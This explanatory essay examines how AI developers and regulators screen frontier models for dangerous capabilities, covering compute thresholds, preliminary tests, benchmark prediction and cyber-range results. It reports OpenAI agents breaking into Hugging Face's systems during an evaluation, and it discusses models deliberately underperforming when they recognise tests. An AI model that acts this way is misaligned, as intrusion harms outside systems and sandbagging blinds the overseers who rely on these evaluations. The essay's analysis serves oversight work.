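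A crude triage test is acceptable only if it rarely misses, and *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) disputes that compute thresholds meet this standard. Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because better data, better training methods and more computation at the time of use can all make a small model more capable. One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, which the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed less than a year later. The Llama model has about 4% of Falcon's parameters but used about 19% of its compute, because it trained on more text. A rule based on compute would still have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

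DeepSeek-R1 is a more serious possible miss for the EU threshold. DeepSeek built this reasoning model on DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with about a third of the threshold compute, and in January 2025 R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on published mathematics and coding tests. Whether R1 counts as a miss depends on how it would do in a full evaluation, which the compute rule doesn't require for models below the threshold. The Commission's power to designate such models is meant for these cases, but it can only be used once someone has noticed the model.

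A fixed threshold also gets worse with time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10²⁵ operations takes only about 1.25 × 10²⁴ two years later. Meanwhile, cheaper hardware lets more developers exceed the threshold with ordinary models. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by June 2025. A fixed threshold can therefore flag more models each year while also missing more of the dangerous ones. The Commission can change the EU threshold, and California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027.

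Compute thresholds cannot detect the kind of danger RTSI is designed to detect. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, the threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Quantizing a model uses a tiny fraction of that, so a quantized copy would not trigger the rule even if it had lost most of its refusals.

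OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, another easily computed measure, for a related purpose. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants developers to agree on capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each one. Perplexity would be used alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold, though OpenAI has not yet proposed an exact one. Because perplexity is measured on the trained model, it would reflect improvements in data and training methods, which the amount of compute does not. But it measures only how well a model predicts text, and it can stay nearly the same while refusals disappear, as in the compressed-cache experiments.

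### Preliminary tests at three companies

The clearest two-stage screen in a developer's policy is no longer in force. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. A model met this standard in either of two ways:

- Its results on automated tests in risky subjects were equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines training compute with improvements in method.
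- Six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

A senior official could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time. The policy stated that "no further testing is necessary" for a model below the standard.

Anthropic chose six months because it had no way to measure the effect of fine-tuning more precisely, and it gave no data showing that a model with less than a fourfold gain is safe. Comparing each new version with the last fully assessed model was sound, because small gains added up. If each version improved by a factor of 1.4, the fifth would be 5.4 times as advanced as the assessed model and would trigger a new assessment. If Anthropic had compared each version only with the one before it, none would have been flagged for its test results.

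Anthropic has since dropped the numbers. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December. The company now publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model used only internally, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks. The policy doesn't define "significantly". Anthropic explains that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold.

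Without a number in the rule, outsiders can't check whether Anthropic applied it correctly, and nobody can calculate its recall on past models. But clearance now matters less than it did, because every three to six months Anthropic publishes a risk report covering all its publicly released models, including those that didn't trigger a separate analysis. A wrongly cleared public model should therefore be reviewed within months, although people will already have been using it.

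The review may be brief. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has more than 60 pages on the risk that the company's models pursue goals of their own. About one of those pages covers models other than the two main ones, Mythos 5 and "Model 2". Anthropic's policy allows it to analyse similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies its screen only to updated models. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it to the public, though it may make an exception for low-risk releases, such as a trial with a few trusted testers. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and Google also believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

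To check the first condition, Google looks at a version's origin, size, types of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks. For the second, it may also run light versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. Requiring both conditions reduces the number of assessments but lowers recall. If each check caught 90% of dangerous updates and their errors were independent, requiring both would catch only 81%. Google could avoid some of this loss by always running the light tests, regardless of the general benchmark scores, because those scores might hardly change if an update improved only one narrow skill, such as finding security flaws.

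The full assessment also has a cutoff. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical capability levels, so that an alert should come before a model reaches a critical level. After an alert, Google's experts examine how close the model is, and if they decide it is still far from the critical level, Google may change the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the alert was premature, but it has the same weakness as any cutoff chosen after seeing the results. Google has a reason to raise the threshold after each false alarm but no reason to lower it after a miss that nobody discovers. Google also says it may adjust thresholds if progress is faster than expected, which could correct some of the upward drift.

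OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies on automated tests that the company can run often. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would indicate that a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. For more certainty, it uses "deep dives", which can include experts trying to misuse the model or laboratory studies. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company takes this approach because models now improve more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and testing has to keep pace. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and can request more tests.

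OpenAI's model Astra went through both stages in 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, reported that after a few days of internal evaluations and expert opinion, the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in the framework. OpenAI gathered more evidence and, 25 days later, announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. Astra was the first model to receive that rating.

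OpenAI changed several safeguards in the same period. In July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) discloses that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and had not covered every run in which models could use tools. OpenAI doesn't say whether this triage left out the run behind the break-in. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the activity it covers.

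OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes further safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access, and a model needs a review before it moves to the next stage. These safeguards don't depend on a preliminary test flagging the model, so they limit the harm that a model missed by the test can do before release. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI applies this to every run, the decision to continue a run will no longer involve a screen.

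### Exemptions for similar models

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers developers a way to comply with the AI Act. It normally expects them to have independent outsiders evaluate a model that may pose systemic risks. A developer can skip this step if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks it has already assessed and accepted. In outline, the new model has to meet three conditions:

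- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin.
- It has no known differences in design, behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

The second condition is a triage screen whose cutoff is the reference model's score. The developer can't adjust the cutoff to suit the new model, but it chooses the benchmarks, and an easy benchmark makes the condition almost meaningless. If the reference model scores 98%, no new model can beat it by more than two percentage points, even if it is far more capable. The benchmarks need to be hard enough that the reference model fails a good share of the tasks.

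Equal or lower benchmark scores also don't show that a model behaves as safely as the original. Judged only on quality, five of the ten dangerous rows in Kadadekar's matrix would pass as no more capable than the original. The third condition should exclude such models, but only if the developer knows that their behaviour has changed, which it may not without testing refusals directly. Adding a short refusal test to the benchmarks would largely solve this problem.

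### Predicting results for stronger models

Preliminary tests save work only if a short test can predict the result of a long one. Researchers call this benchmark prediction. They collect the results of many earlier models on a full benchmark, pick a small set of its questions, and use a new model's answers to those questions to estimate its full score.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods of predicting a model's benchmark score from a small set of questions, using 19 benchmarks, in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. Simply choosing the questions at random and fitting a regression to earlier models' results did better than most of the other methods. The methods worked best when the new model resembled earlier ones. When it was more accurate than any model in the data, their predictions became much worse, and no existing method consistently beat the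 plain average score on a random set of questions. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt designed a method that modestly beat this average, but it also worked better for models similar to earlier ones.

The failure occurs because a question that every earlier model got wrong can't distinguish between those models, so fitting a method to their results provides no basis for choosing that question or giving it any weight. But a stronger model may be the first to answer it correctly. The hardest questions are often the most important for a safety screen, and earlier models provide no data on what success at them looks like.

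A developer can instead use the plain average on a random sample of tasks, which requires no assumptions about earlier models but has a wider margin of error. If a new model solves 45 of 50 random tasks, the Wilson interval for its full score runs from 79% to 96%. With an alert threshold of 95%, the developer should flag this model even though it scored only 90% on the sample, because its full score could be above the threshold.

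More recent methods try to predict a model's benchmark score without giving it any of the benchmark's questions. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) describes the problem for cases where few models have taken the test and those that did often answered different questions. The prediction must rely on the new model's answers on other tasks and other models' answers on this one. Used as a safety screen, this would let a developer clear a model without the expense of testing for the danger itself. But if no earlier model had the dangerous ability, the other models' answers would all be failures, and the prediction would have no examples of success to draw on.

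*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) estimates how reliable each predicted benchmark score is. It examines 133 benchmarks to find what makes a score hard to predict, such as having few results or no closely related benchmark, and combines these warning signs with how much different predictors disagree. A developer could use the estimate to send every uncertain case to full evaluation. However, agreement between predictors is weaker evidence of reliability for frontier models, because the predictors learned from the same earlier models and can all be wrong in the same direction.

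Cybersecurity tests in 2026 show how quickly a model can exceed the range of earlier results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. By December 1, two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest one, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Both took over the network without help in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken it over. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

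The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. But the network was well secured and had no deliberate weaknesses, and both models did original security research to get in.

Every model failed this hardest range in early 2026, so a screen built from it then could not have told them apart. The result then went from no successes to success in every completed run. Google's alert thresholds depend on a model showing some sign before it reaches the critical level, and a pass-or-fail test whose results change this abruptly provides none. A test that recorded how many steps of the attack a model completed might give an earlier warning. Anthropic lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its August risk report.

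### One confirmed Critical model

Recall is hard to estimate mainly because so few frontier models have crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI's preliminary tests caught Astra, the only model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity at the time. With one model caught out of one, the exact one-sided lower bound on recall is 5%. The UK AI Security Institute thinks its results support the same rating for GPT-6.2 Astra, but even if these two closely related models counted as independent cases, the bound would rise only to 22%. Showing 90% recall takes at least 29 independent dangerous models, as calculated earlier, and by the time that many exist, results from the first ones will probably be a poor basis for predicting how well the tests catch the latest.

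There is a little evidence about cleared models. OpenAI did not rate Sol as Critical, and Sol failed on the hardest range, which is consistent with that decision. This is the kind of outside check needed, but it covers only one model, one danger and one simulated network.

Precautionary decisions also make it harder to count how often a screen is right. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to treat a model as dangerous if it couldn't show otherwise. In May 2025, it applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 on this basis, without having determined that the model had crossed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons. The model therefore has no definite reference label. Researchers who count such models as dangerous may credit a screen with catching models that were safe, but excluding them leaves hardly any cases.

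A model might also perform badly on purpose. Capability tests rely on the model trying to succeed. A model that recognises a test and holds back could hide a capability in both the preliminary tests and the full evaluation, so comparing the two results would not reveal that the preliminary tests had missed it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Anthropic warns in its risk report that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

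Developers could publish more of the data needed to validate their quick tests. A company that runs both quick tests and a full assessment on a new model already has the paired results. It could publish the quick score and the full verdict for each model, including those it found safe, which would at least show how many false alarms to expect. It could also measure recall at lower levels of danger. Google's framework now includes "tracked" capability levels below its critical ones, and more models should reach these. A quick test that often missed models at the lower level would be hard to trust at the higher one, while good results at the lower level would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the two levels may involve different abilities.

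The best defence of the current rules is that they don't rely on a screen's score alone. Developers set alert levels below the point of real danger and involve experts when the results are unclear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical analysis of the policy, notes that OpenAI treats any one measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound. OpenAI showed this caution with Astra when it announced the possible danger and tightened its monitoring weeks before it was sure.

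This defence is convincing for a model that gets a suspicious score and is then reviewed by experts. It is weaker for an update that experts never review because its general benchmarks hardly changed, or for a small model below a compute threshold. Expert judgement also has a miss rate, which nobody has measured. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the company for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. If developers recorded the experts' verdict separately from the test scores before each release, later evaluations could show how often each was wrong.
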